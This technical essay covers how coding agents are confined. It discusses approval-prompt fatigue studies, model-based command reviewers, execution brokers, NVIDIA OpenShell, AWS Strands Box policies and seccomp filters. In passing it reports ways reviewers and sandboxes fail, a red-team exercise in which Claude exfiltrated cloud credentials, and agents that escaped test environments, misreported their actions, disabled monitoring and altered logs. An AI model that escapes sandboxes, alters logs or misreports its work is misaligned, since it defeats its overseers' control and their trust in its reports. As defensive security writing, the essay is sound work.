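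A gate could read the script as well. The one in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* computes a fingerprint of a program's contents when the command gives its path, so a rule could allow only a reviewed version. But a script may load other files and download data as it runs, so even a reviewed script can do something new. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an application can inspect a command before it starts, but can't see or control the processes that follow. Operating-system controls cover those processes however they started.

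These weaknesses are widespread. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey from mid-2026, found that untrusted text could cause 10 of 11 popular open-source agents to run a harmful command if the model complied and someone had switched off approval or the sandbox.

### How people answer approval prompts

A person can check things that pattern matching can't, such as whether a command makes sense for the job. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their decisions about an agent's action depended on its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Applying these criteria takes attention, and an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day.

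Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a later post from the company reports 97 percent. These rates prove little by themselves, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6 percent). They refused about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

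The testers were working in a practice environment and had little to lose by clicking yes, so developers working on their own code may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with a second model. But an independent survey gives little reason to think developers are careful.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64 percent often did so for at least one type, 21 percent for reading secrets or other sensitive files, and 36 percent for using the internet or connected services. Carefully reading the agent's code made no clear difference, as 61 percent of the developers who did it still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Among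 developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the survey can't explain the gap, but it counts against the idea that warning people about incidents will make them read prompts.

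Fatigue aside, even a careful reader may not learn much from a prompt. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not convey what the command would do, with some incidents involving both. A developer who carefully reads "run pytest" still can't tell what the newly installed package will do.

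*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they decide in advance what an agent may do. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

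The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Users had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the user approved them when prompted. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it does show that fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers.

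### A second model as the reviewer

A model can read every command without getting tired, and vendors have started using one to check commands in place of the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Users of commercial agents often have to choose between answering frequent prompts and relying on a model whose decisions they can't easily inspect.

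Claude Code's version, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, since version control records the edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a second model for review. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool output because injected instructions usually arrive there.

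The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. It then reviews only the flagged actions again, this time writing out its reasoning. If it still refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness escalates to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

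In the billing job, the reviewer would see the developer's request, the agent's changes to the library and the command that runs the test. If the agent had written a script to delete files, the reviewer could read that too, because the agent would have written it through a tool call. But the code inside the installed package never appears in a tool call, so neither the reviewer nor a denylist can inspect it.

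In Anthropic's first evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user's request to clean up a proposed change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

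The later experiment with testers gave a better result, with auto mode blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so having both check every command would have blocked few more than auto mode alone. The comparison might be different with alert reviewers who knew the systems at stake.

OpenAI uses a reviewer to check an agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the main agent keeps the same file and network limits, and only the reviewer of its requests to exceed them changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

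In tests on synthetic cases, the OpenAI reviewer refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt-injection attacks meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, because their own testers misled it. They also say it does not defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

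A reviewer that relies on the user's intent also fails when an attacker fools the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included steps to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Since the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

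### Fewer interruptions inside a sandbox

A sandbox removes the need for many prompts, because a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need approval. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, published on Cursor's own site in February 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. The remaining requests are mostly for internet access. Cursor's earlier announcement, *Agent Sandboxing*, says the company chose sandboxing over building "extremely granular allowlist functionality".

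Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use, a larger reduction than Cursor's. But Cursor counted how often agents stopped and Anthropic counted prompts, and the results also depend on how many commands each product allowed without asking before sandboxing, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is twice as good.

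Model approval reduces interruptions further. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox alone would have left 720 requests for the user, and the reviewer reduced these to three. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. All these figures come from companies selling the products, and they measure convenience, not whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

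The billing agent would need to reach outside the sandbox only for the package installation, so the developer might see one prompt during the job, or none if a rule already allows access to the package server.

### Mistakes and irreversible actions

Textual checks are still useful for catching mistakes. An agent that misunderstands a request has no reason to disguise its command, so even a simple pattern may catch it. Context helps too, and auto mode's reviewer receives the current state of the project's version history before a command that could discard uncommitted work. Anthropic says the reviewer also stopped one of the company's own agents from killing processes across roughly two thousand groups of containers. NVIDIA considers command lists redundant when the operating system enforces the right limits, but possibly useful if the sandbox is misconfigured.

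Approval matters most for harmful actions that the sandbox has to allow. The developer can throw away a ruined copy of the billing code, but a sandbox on the laptop can't restore a remote database. If the job requires a connection to that database, the network rules must allow it, and the agent can send a deletion over the same connection as a harmless query. The deletion at PocketOS was a valid request of this kind. Anthropic, which made auto mode the default for most of its plans, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

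A prompt asking for approval should be rare and describe the command's consequence. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably have more to do with taste than with danger, but the rejections show that people don't approve everything by reflex. Before approving the deletion of a database, a developer needs to know which one it is, how much it holds and whether a working backup exists, and the command may not show any of this. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because if a user rejects only one command, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing.

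An approval should also apply only once. NVIDIA advises against storing approvals for actions that break the sandbox's limits, since an attacker could reuse them. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

A harness that checks the text of commands for deletions will miss one inside a script, however good its approval prompt is. Approval is more reliable at a point every deletion must pass through, such as the database service or a broker that holds the password. Either can refuse every deletion until a person confirms it, whichever program sent the request.

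## The execution broker: from requested command to confined process

An execution broker decides which files, network addresses and resources a command may use, builds an environment that offers only those, and runs the command there. It doesn't have to work out what the command will do, so it can pass the agent's `pytest` command to a shell inside the environment without parsing it. This avoids the risk of the broker parsing the command differently from the shell.

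AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a technical guide, distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. A valid request has a form the broker accepts. An authorised request is one the current policy allows the caller to make. An isolated command can use only the powers the broker has given it. The `run_tests` tool provided validity and authorisation but not isolation.

### One request from start to finish

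The developer writes a policy when assigning the repair. In a simplified format, it might look like this:

```
task: billing-fix        caller: billing-agent        expires: 17:00
shell:
  read:        system programs, /libraries, /workspace
  write:       /workspace, except /workspace/tests
  network:     none
  variables:   PATH, HOME, LANG
  limits:      300 seconds, 64 kilobytes of output
  afterwards:  keep /workspace, discard everything else
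install:
  program:     package installer, one approved name and version
  write:       /libraries
  network:     package server only
```

After installing the package and editing the library, the agent wants to run the test. The harness sends the broker this request:

```
{"id": 17, "action": "shell", "directory": "/workspace",
 "command": "pytest tests/test_inv*.py 2>&1 | tail -n 40",
 "time_limit": 60}
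```

The broker then follows a fixed procedure:

```
handle(connection, request):
    caller = authenticate(connection)
    policy = current_policy(caller.task)
    rule   = decide(policy, request, history(caller.task))
    log("decision", caller, request, policy.version, rule)
    if rule denies the request:
        return refusal(rule.reason)

    box = new_environment()
    try:
        prepare(box, rule)                   # files, network, resource limits
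        launcher = start_launcher(box)       # the broker's own code
        apply_restrictions(launcher, rule)
        launcher.replace_with("/bin/sh", "-c", request.command)
        return stream_output(box, rule.output_limit, rule.time_limit)
    finally:
        kill_everything(box)
        log("outcome", box)
        keep_or_discard(box, rule)
```

The broker identifies the calling agent from the connection, for example by a key it issued when the task began, so the request doesn't include the agent's name. If agents could state their own names, a hijacked billing agent could claim the permissions of the agent that publishes releases.

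The broker reloads the policy, finds the `shell` rule and takes the shorter of the two time limits, 60 seconds. It then builds an environment with the listed directories and no network connection. The broker's launcher, a small program, starts inside it. The launcher closes any files it has inherited, clears the environment variables, switches to an unprivileged account and installs the limits on files and system calls. It replaces itself with the shell only after these steps, so the shell keeps all of the restrictions and passes them on to `pytest`.

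The broker forwards the test's output as it arrives. After 64 kilobytes it discards the rest but keeps reading, because a program can stall if nothing reads its output. When the shell exits or the 60 seconds run out, the broker kills every process left in the environment, including any database the test started and left running. It releases the workspace only after that, so no leftover process can alter the patch while the developer is reading it.

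The log now holds two entries for the request:

```
14:32:08 #17 decision caller=billing-agent task=billing-fix policy=3
         rule=shell result=allow
         command="pytest tests/test_inv*.py 2>&1 | tail -n 40"
14:32:17 #17 outcome  restrictions=all ended=exit status=0 seconds=8.6
         output=2913 truncated=no leftover_processes=1 workspace=keep
```

The status of zero belongs to `tail`, so the log doesn't show whether the invoice test passed.

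### Why the order matters

On Linux, a process that restricts itself with seccomp or Landlock also restricts the processes it starts later, but not those it has already started. If the broker started the test and then confined it, a process that the test launched in the first few milliseconds could remain unconfined. AI Engineer notes that the Open Container Initiative, which sets an industry standard for containers, separates creating a container from starting it for this reason. Under that standard, the software must apply every configured property before the user's program runs, and must not create the container if it fails to apply one.

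Landlock doesn't take away access to inherited files that were already open when the restriction began, so the launcher has to close them itself. AI Engineer describes a 2024 security advisory for runc, a program that sets up containers. Leaked file descriptors and faulty checks of the working directory could give a container access to the host's files. Such mistakes during setup can expose those files even if the final restrictions are correct.

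The launcher also has to finish any setup that needs its privileges before it gives them up. Attaching directories usually requires more authority than the test should have, and the system call filter may block calls that the setup needs, so the launcher applies the filter near the end.

Brightwave's *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* describes a broker that lets the company's cloud-based research agents work with files on a user's computer. The broker records each intended change before making it, and refuses the change if it can't save the record. A crash can therefore leave a recorded intention with no outcome, which an investigator can follow up, whereas logging only after the change could leave a deleted file and no record of the request.

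### Refusing to run without a restriction

If the developer's Linux kernel is too old for Landlock, the broker could skip the file limits and run the test anyway, and the output would probably look the same. But the policy allowed an arbitrary command only because the file limits would keep it from reading the developer's keys. Without them, the broker would be running something nobody had approved. Brightwave calls a sandbox that falls back to ordinary execution "a security boundary with an off switch the attacker can reach". An attacker may also be able to cause the failure, for instance by using up a resource the setup needs.

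In the pseudocode, every function raises an error if it can't finish, and nothing catches the error, so a failure before the `replace_with` line means that the agent's command never runs, which engineers call failing closed. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, lets the user choose whether Landlock fails closed. According to NVIDIA, the `best_effort` setting uses whatever version of Landlock the kernel supports, while `hard_requirement` stops with an error if the required version is missing. `hard_requirement` is the right setting for an agent that reads strangers' text. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that since version 0.1.6, from October 2026, OpenShell's management server also won't start unless the operator has set up authentication.

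When a broker fails closed, users can lose a feature. Grida's *Desktop agent authority*, a design document for a desktop application, says the shell is withheld on Windows because its confinement isn't ready there yet. Grida still offers fixed file tools there, and the document lists this as a known departure from Grida's own rule. Brightwave makes a similar compromise deliberately, letting its agents read and import files on a computer where it can't confine a shell. Allowing this limited access is better than refusing all access, which might tempt a developer with a deadline to turn off the sandbox.

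A broker can also fail open because of a configuration mistake that raises no error. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, by the consultancy Convective, cites a tool that GitHub released in September 2026 to check companies' settings for its Copilot assistant, because malformed settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A default setting can have the same effect. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, as it stood in mid-2026, described a default `audit` mode for rules about individual web requests, in which OpenShell logged violations but let the traffic through. NVIDIA sensibly recommended this mode for testing new rules before enforcing them, but a developer who forgets to turn on enforcement will log violations without blocking them.

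The broker can catch many of these mistakes by testing the environment before using it. For the billing job, its launcher could try to open a file outside the workspace and connect to an outside address, then refuse to continue if either attempt succeeds.

### Where the broker runs

The easiest place to put a broker is inside the agent's process, as a function that the harness calls before each tool runs. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works this way. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the toolkit's description as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The paper objects that such a check, like checks on command text, can't control the programs a tool starts. A plugin loaded into the same process can also overwrite the check. The paper promotes a rival design, but its objection holds for any check that shares memory with the code it checks.

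Brightwave's broker runs as a separate process with its own memory, so a faulty plugin in the harness can't rewrite the broker's rules. The broker accepts only requests of predefined types, and it receives them on a different channel from the user's consent. When a user picks a folder in a system dialog, the desktop application reports the choice on the consent channel. The agent can send requests only on the other channel, so a hijacked agent can ask for a folder but can't approve its own request. The design fails if the desktop application ever reports consent that the user didn't give, so the application is more important than Brightwave suggests when it describes it as a relay with no security logic.

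The broker must run under its own account, and the agent's commands must run in a sandbox that excludes the broker's files. If the commands ran unconfined under the broker's account, they could stop the broker or edit its policy file, even if the broker had separate memory.

The broker is most secure outside the agent's environment, in another container or on another machine. An agent that gains complete control of its own environment then still can't reach the policy. NVIDIA (2026) argued for this placement in September, after several leading AI developers had reported that agents broke out of test environments and that some misreported what they had done. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) add in *Airlock* that the controls are only as strong as the isolation between the agent and the component supervising it. Two containers on one machine share a kernel, and an agent that takes over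 the kernel controls both, so their design uses separate, hardware-protected virtual machines.

A broker further from the agent usually has less information about the task. A function inside the harness can read the user's request and the conversation, while a broker in another container may receive only an attempt to open a connection. Developers can use both, the function to catch mistakes and the outer broker to set the limits. For the billing job on a laptop, I would want the broker to be at least a separate process under its own account.

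### The whole agent or only its commands

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes, released in November 2026, that leave the agent on the user's Mac and send only its commands to a sandbox. One emulates a PC inside Node.js, a program for running JavaScript. Another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses Quicksand, a Microsoft project built on the QEMU emulator. All three accept requests in the same format, so Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi can use any of them.

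The user starts a sandbox server and lists the folders it may use, marking each as read-only or writable. The agent sends a command to the server, which runs it in a small Linux system and returns the output. The command can't reach the internet unless the user turns on a proxy and lists the permitted hosts. The proxy can also add passwords to requests without revealing them to the agent. A web page shows a log of network requests.

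Willison considered putting the whole agent in the sandbox, as the hosting company Fly does with its Sprites product. He rejected this because an agent could then modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because a boundary around the commands alone is clearer and easier to audit. He also wanted protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, since smaller and cheaper models make more mistakes and fall for prompt injection more easily. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes the same two options, and the toolkit also keeps the agent outside the sandbox.

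An external sandbox keeps the conversation history and the key for the model service out of reach of `pytest`, so a test can't rewrite the agent's transcript the way the agents studied by Li and colleagues could. But the harness still has all the developer's permissions, and so does any tool that doesn't send its work to the sandbox. Willison's instructions for Pi therefore turn off its built-in tools. If a developer left the ordinary file tool on, the agent could use it to read private keys, however tightly the sandbox confined the shell.

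Confining the whole agent covers every tool and plugin at once. But the harness then shares an environment with the code it runs, so the test may be able to change the harness's settings, and any secrets the harness needs must come from outside. A developer can avoid both problems by putting the harness in an outer sandbox and its commands in a stricter inner one, although this takes more work to set up. For the billing job, an external sandbox is enough if the harness has no other tools that reach the laptop. The developer should give the sandbox a copy of the project, because Willison's quick-start example makes the real project folder writable.

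### How NVIDIA OpenShell divides the work

OpenShell confines the whole agent and puts most of the control outside it. In the design Abdollahi and colleagues describe, users deal only with the gateway, a management server where they create agents, set policies and supply credentials. For each agent, the gateway starts a supervisor, which checks outgoing traffic against the policy and makes the permitted connections itself. The agent runs in a sandbox with a small unprivileged process that OpenShell calls a broker.

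OpenShell's broker does much less than an execution broker, and it doesn't set policy or hold credentials. It starts the agent as a child process, uses Landlock to limit the files the agent can reach, and uses seccomp to catch the agent's attempts to open network connections, which it forwards to the supervisor. The gateway and supervisor do most of an execution broker's work, with help from a compute driver that places the sandbox and supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers.

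Suppose the invoice test tries to look up an exchange rate. OpenShell's broker catches the call and passes it to the supervisor, which finds no rule permitting the address and refuses it. Even if the agent took over the broker, it couldn't connect directly, because the compute driver blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

This separation is recent. The May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described the supervisor as running inside every sandbox. By October, NVIDIA (2026) described the supervisor as running "completely separate to the sandbox". Anyone relying on an older description or installation should check where their supervisor runs.

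OpenShell sets the limits on files and processes when it creates the sandbox, whereas the pseudocode decides on each command. An operator has to recreate the sandbox to change those limits, but network rules can change while the agent works. The billing agent could therefore run a hundred test commands without a decision from the supervisor, as long as none tried to use the network. This makes OpenShell faster and simpler to run, but it can't give one shell command fewer file permissions than another unless they run in different sandboxes.

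Another component, the policy prover, checks whether a policy stays within a ceiling set by the organisation. According to NVIDIA, it either proves that the permissions stay within the ceiling or produces a concrete action that would exceed it. Software can do this for policies, though not for arbitrary commands, if the policy language is limited enough. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as one reason for adopting Cedar, an open policy language from AWS. Comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether one policy permits something another forbids. The proof covers only the permissions the policy describes, so it can't reveal a bug in the code that enforces them.

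### Decisions based on what the agent has already done

Some actions are harmless alone but dangerous in sequence. The billing job includes reading a customer's invoice and contacting the package server, but an agent that does them in that order could be leaking the invoice. A rule applied to each request separately has to allow both or forbid one.

AWS's Strands Box, released in October 2026 as a preview for Apple silicon Macs, considers an agent's earlier actions when deciding whether to allow a new one. According to Zorz (2026), it runs the agent in a sandbox enforced by macOS and sends its actions through four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for outside tool servers and a gateway for network traffic. Each checkpoint checks actions against a policy engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits. All four write to a shared history, so a rule can block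 web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script.

Other rules can let an agent publish code only after the tests pass, or limit its payments to $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post three messages to the chat service Slack in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying random alternatives. Naming the rule matters because, as the AWS engineer Marc Brooker wrote in a March 2026 post, agents are persistent and work around problems, which is why people use them and also why they need a policy and a box.

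The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar to cover sequences of earlier actions (McDaniel, *AWS Dogwood*, 2026). That month, *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) described the public code as a reference interpreter not meant for production.

*Sapien* (2026) presents a policy engine with a stricter approach, in which the policy defines every complete sequence of tool calls that a task may use. If *h* is the history so far and *a* is the next call, the engine allows *a* only when some permitted sequence begins with *h* followed by *a*. A simplified policy for the billing job could be:

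`read* install ((read | edit)* test)+ submit`

The asterisk means zero or more times, the vertical bar means "or", and the plus sign means one or more times. After `read, install, edit`, the agent may run the test but not submit the patch, because `submit` has to follow a `test`. It can never install a second package. Sapien's rules can also compare the arguments and results of different calls, so a fuller version could require the last test to pass.

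Repairs are hard to predict, and this policy stops the agent if the billing library turns out to need two packages. Sapien can leave gaps in a sequence and fill them with generated rules during the run, and it can ask a language model to judge conditions written in ordinary English. Both make the policy more flexible, but a condition that a model judges is not a firm limit. Simple prohibitions, such as "no network after reading customer data", are easier to write and will probably be more useful for open-ended work.

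A history rule can also fail if the recorded events are wrong or incomplete. If the broker took the exit status of the agent's piped command as the test result, a failing test would count as a pass. Strands Box has a larger gap because a user can grant the agent direct access to chosen files, and Zorz reports that reads and writes to those files don't reach the policy engine or its history. If the developer gave the agent direct access to the billing workspace, the agent could pass the test, change the code and publish it, and the engine would have no record of the change. The engine can check and record access to such files if the developer leaves them off the direct list and makes the agent reach them through the interpreters.

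### How a broker can fail

A broker often has more authority than any agent it controls, which makes it an attractive target for a confused-deputy attack. Like the compiler in MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, it acts for two parties, here the agent and the developer. If the billing agent asks the broker to save test output to a path the agent chooses, and the broker writes the file with its own permissions, the agent can overwrite the policy. The broker should make such changes from inside the sandbox, with the command's permissions.

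Access to the Docker service's control socket is a more drastic example. AI Engineer warns that a program with this access can have the service attach the host's entire file system to a new container. This doesn't require a kernel flaw, because attaching file systems is a normal function of the service. A broker may need the socket, but no process it starts should inherit access to it. Developers can reduce the damage from a faulty broker by splitting it, so that the part that reads requests can't create containers and the part that creates them accepts only a few fixed instructions.

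Every request comes from a possibly hijacked agent, and the output comes from code that strangers wrote. Any part of the broker that interprets either is open to attack. Fixed message formats and size limits help, as does passing the command string uninterpreted to the shell in the sandbox. Strands Box instead interprets shell and Python code itself. This avoids the mismatch between a checker and the real shell, but AWS has to maintain far more trusted code. Brooker acknowledged to Zorz that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS wrote the code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and tested it with many malformed inputs. That should reduce the number of bugs, but Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for small mechanisms still counts against the design.

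Permissions can last longer than the task that needed them. According to OpenShell's mid-2026 documentation, when an operator approved a blocked address, it stayed in the running sandbox's policy until the sandbox was destroyed. An approval for one package download would therefore have applied to every later test. OpenShell's supervisor also kept its last working policy if it couldn't fetch a new one, which let work continue through a brief fault but could leave an agent with a permission that the developer had just withdrawn. An expiry time in the policy itself would limit how long the agent kept it. Brightwave stores pending approvals so that they survive a restart, but lets them lapse after some hours. Withdrawing access to files also means ending any process that already has them open.

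The agent must not be able to edit the log. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits after recent escapes found agents that had disabled monitoring and altered logs. The broker should write its log outside the sandbox, under an account the agent can't use, and preferably send a copy to another machine in case the broker is compromised. It should also store the agent's text as data in a marked field. Otherwise a command containing a line break could create what looks like a separate, genuine entry.

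Brightwave's log records which permission allowed each action, which helps an investigator find the rule that was too broad. It leaves out file contents and full paths because a list of someone's private files is sensitive. Command lines need the same caution because they sometimes contain passwords. Even a complete and untouched log covers only what passed through the broker. For request 17, it shows that `pytest` ran for 8.6 seconds with no network, but not which files the new package read while it ran.

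## Filtering system calls

Near the end of its setup, the broker's launcher installs a filter that the kernel runs on every system call `pytest` or the newly installed package makes. On Linux, this mechanism is called seccomp (secure computing). A seccomp filter is fast, the filtered process can't remove it, and it can block access to whole areas of the kernel. But it can't distinguish one file from another, so a sandbox also needs other controls.

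### How a filter works

Seccomp's strict mode allows a program only to read and write files it already has open, return from a signal handler and exit. That is enough for a program that only does arithmetic, but `pytest` couldn't start. In filter mode, the launcher supplies the rules as a small program for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a simple language first used to select network packets.

According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, an ordinary process must set `no_new_privs` before it may install a filter. The process can't undo this setting, which stops it from gaining privileges by starting another program. Without the requirement, a user could install a filter that makes the call for giving up root privileges report success without doing anything. The user could then start a privileged program such as `sudo`, which would carry on as root.

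The shell and every process it starts inherit the filter. A process may add its own filters, but the kernel runs all of them on each system call and applies the strictest result, so a hijacked test can only restrict itself further.

For each call, the filter receives the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw 64-bit numbers. It then returns one of several results, of which these are the most useful, from least to most strict:

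| Result | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Allow | Runs the call |
| Log | Runs the call and records it |
| Notify | Suspends the call and passes it to a supervisor process |
| Error | Skips the call and gives the program an error number that the filter chose |
| Kill | Skips the call and ends the process |

A filter needs to check the architecture code as well as the call number because a 64-bit PC can also run 32-bit programs, which number their calls differently. Call 102 asks for the current user's ID in the 64-bit numbering, but in the 32-bit numbering it can create a network connection. A filter that checks only the number, and allows call 102 so that programs can look up the user's ID, could also let a 32-bit program connect to the network. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes failing to check the architecture as the biggest pitfall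 in using seccomp.

### A filter for the billing job

A simplified filter for the agent's shell commands might look like this:

```
if the architecture is not 64-bit x86:            kill
if the call is init_module, kexec_load or reboot: kill
if the call is socket:
    if argument 1 is 1 (local connections):       allow
    otherwise:                                    error 97, "address family not supported"
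if the call is on this list:                      allow
    openat, read, write, close, mmap, clone,
    execve, wait4, connect, unlink, ...
otherwise:                                        error 1, "operation not permitted"
```

The rule for `socket`, the call that creates one end of a connection, lets the test talk to a database on the same machine through a local socket but not to the internet. Here are three calls that processes might make during a test run:

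| What the program does | What the filter receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest` opens `tests/test_invoice.py` | Call 257 (`openat`), with a memory address as its second argument | Allow |
| The test looks up an exchange rate online | Call 41 (`socket`), with 2 as its first argument | Error 97 |
| Compiled code in the new package tries to load a module into the kernel | Call 175 (`init_module`) | Kill |

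The first call is on the list, so the kernel goes on to its ordinary permission checks. In the second, the number 2 stands for an ordinary internet connection. The kernel doesn't create the socket, Python reports the error, and the agent can read the message in the test's output. The third call, which would load code into the kernel, ends the process immediately. No legitimate billing test does this, so the developer loses nothing by ending the run, and a killed process is a clearer sign of trouble than another error message.

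### Allowlists, denylists and Docker's default profile

The billing filter is an allowlist, which Linux man-pages strongly recommend over a denylist. Somebody has to update a denylist whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call or option. A denylist can also miss a different representation of a forbidden value. For example, many calls use only the lower half of a 64-bit argument, while the filter receives all of it. A rule that forbids one exact 64-bit number may then let through another that the kernel treats as the same.

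A system call can also have a second number. Linux's x32 calling convention uses the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit programs but sets one extra bit in the call number, so a denylist has to include both versions of every number it blocks. The billing filter blocks the x32 versions because none of them is on its allowlist.

Docker's default profile is an allowlist for programs not known in advance, which is also what an agent's shell needs. Docker describes it as "moderately protective" and says it disables around 44 system calls out of more than 300. That count is out of date, since it already appeared in Docker's documentation in February 2016. The current documentation lists 55 significant calls that the profile blocks, in a table described as incomplete. An exact total would be misleading because Docker blocks some of these calls only with certain arguments or on certain kernels.

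The table gives a reason for each blocked call. Docker blocks changes to the clock because all containers on a machine share it, and blocks `open_by_handle_at` because it once let a program break out of a container. `personality`, which can make Linux imitate other systems, is "not inherently dangerous, but poorly tested". Many of the blocked calls also require administrator privileges that containers normally lack, so the filter is a second barrier if the limits on privileges fail.

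Docker's default profile did not block Copy Fail, a kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026. The flaw was in a type of socket through which programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions, and the profile allowed these sockets (Docker, 2026). A program that could create one could change the kernel's cached copy of any file it could read, and every other process on the machine would then read the altered version. The flaw affected kernels going back to 2017.

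The type of socket is a plain number, 38, so a filter can block it. Emily (2026) posted a rule for this to a security mailing list in May. It returns error 97 when `socket` or the related call `socketpair` has 38 as its first argument. Docker added a similar rule in version 29.4.2, but programs could still create the socket through an older call, `socketcall`. This call handles many network operations and gives the kernel only the memory address of their arguments. A filter can't read the arguments there, so Docker blocked `socketcall` completely.

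That broke networking for many 32-bit programs in containers, including game software and programs written in the Go language. Docker allowed `socketcall` again in version 29.4.3 and moved part of the ban to AppArmor and SELinux, security systems that run inside the kernel. They check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. On a machine with neither system, the route through `socketcall` stays open until someone installs a corrected kernel. (Docker's table of blocked calls still includes `socketcall`, which conflicts with Docker's own account of the change.)

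The first line of the billing filter avoids the problem by ending any process that makes a 32-bit system call. Docker can't do that by default because some of its users need 32-bit programs. A developer who knows what a job requires can often use a simpler and stricter rule than a company that has to support everyone's software.

### File names and network addresses

To open a file, a program stores the file's name in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer, the address of that memory. Programs pass network addresses the same way. A BPF filter can't follow pointers, so it can't read file names or network addresses. If the new package opened the developer's login key instead of the invoice test, the filter would receive the same call number with a different memory address, so it couldn't identify the file.

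If the test's database used an ordinary network port on the same machine instead of a local socket, the billing filter would block the connection. The same limitation would prevent the developer from adding an exception for local addresses, because the destination is behind a pointer in the later `connect` call. The developer would have to allow internet sockets in the filter and rely on network isolation to keep the traffic on the machine.

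Some newer system calls are harder to filter. For example, `clone3`, which creates processes, takes its options from a structure in memory that the filter can't read. A common workaround is to answer `clone3` with the error "function not implemented". The program then usually falls back to the older `clone`, which takes its options as a plain number that the filter can check.

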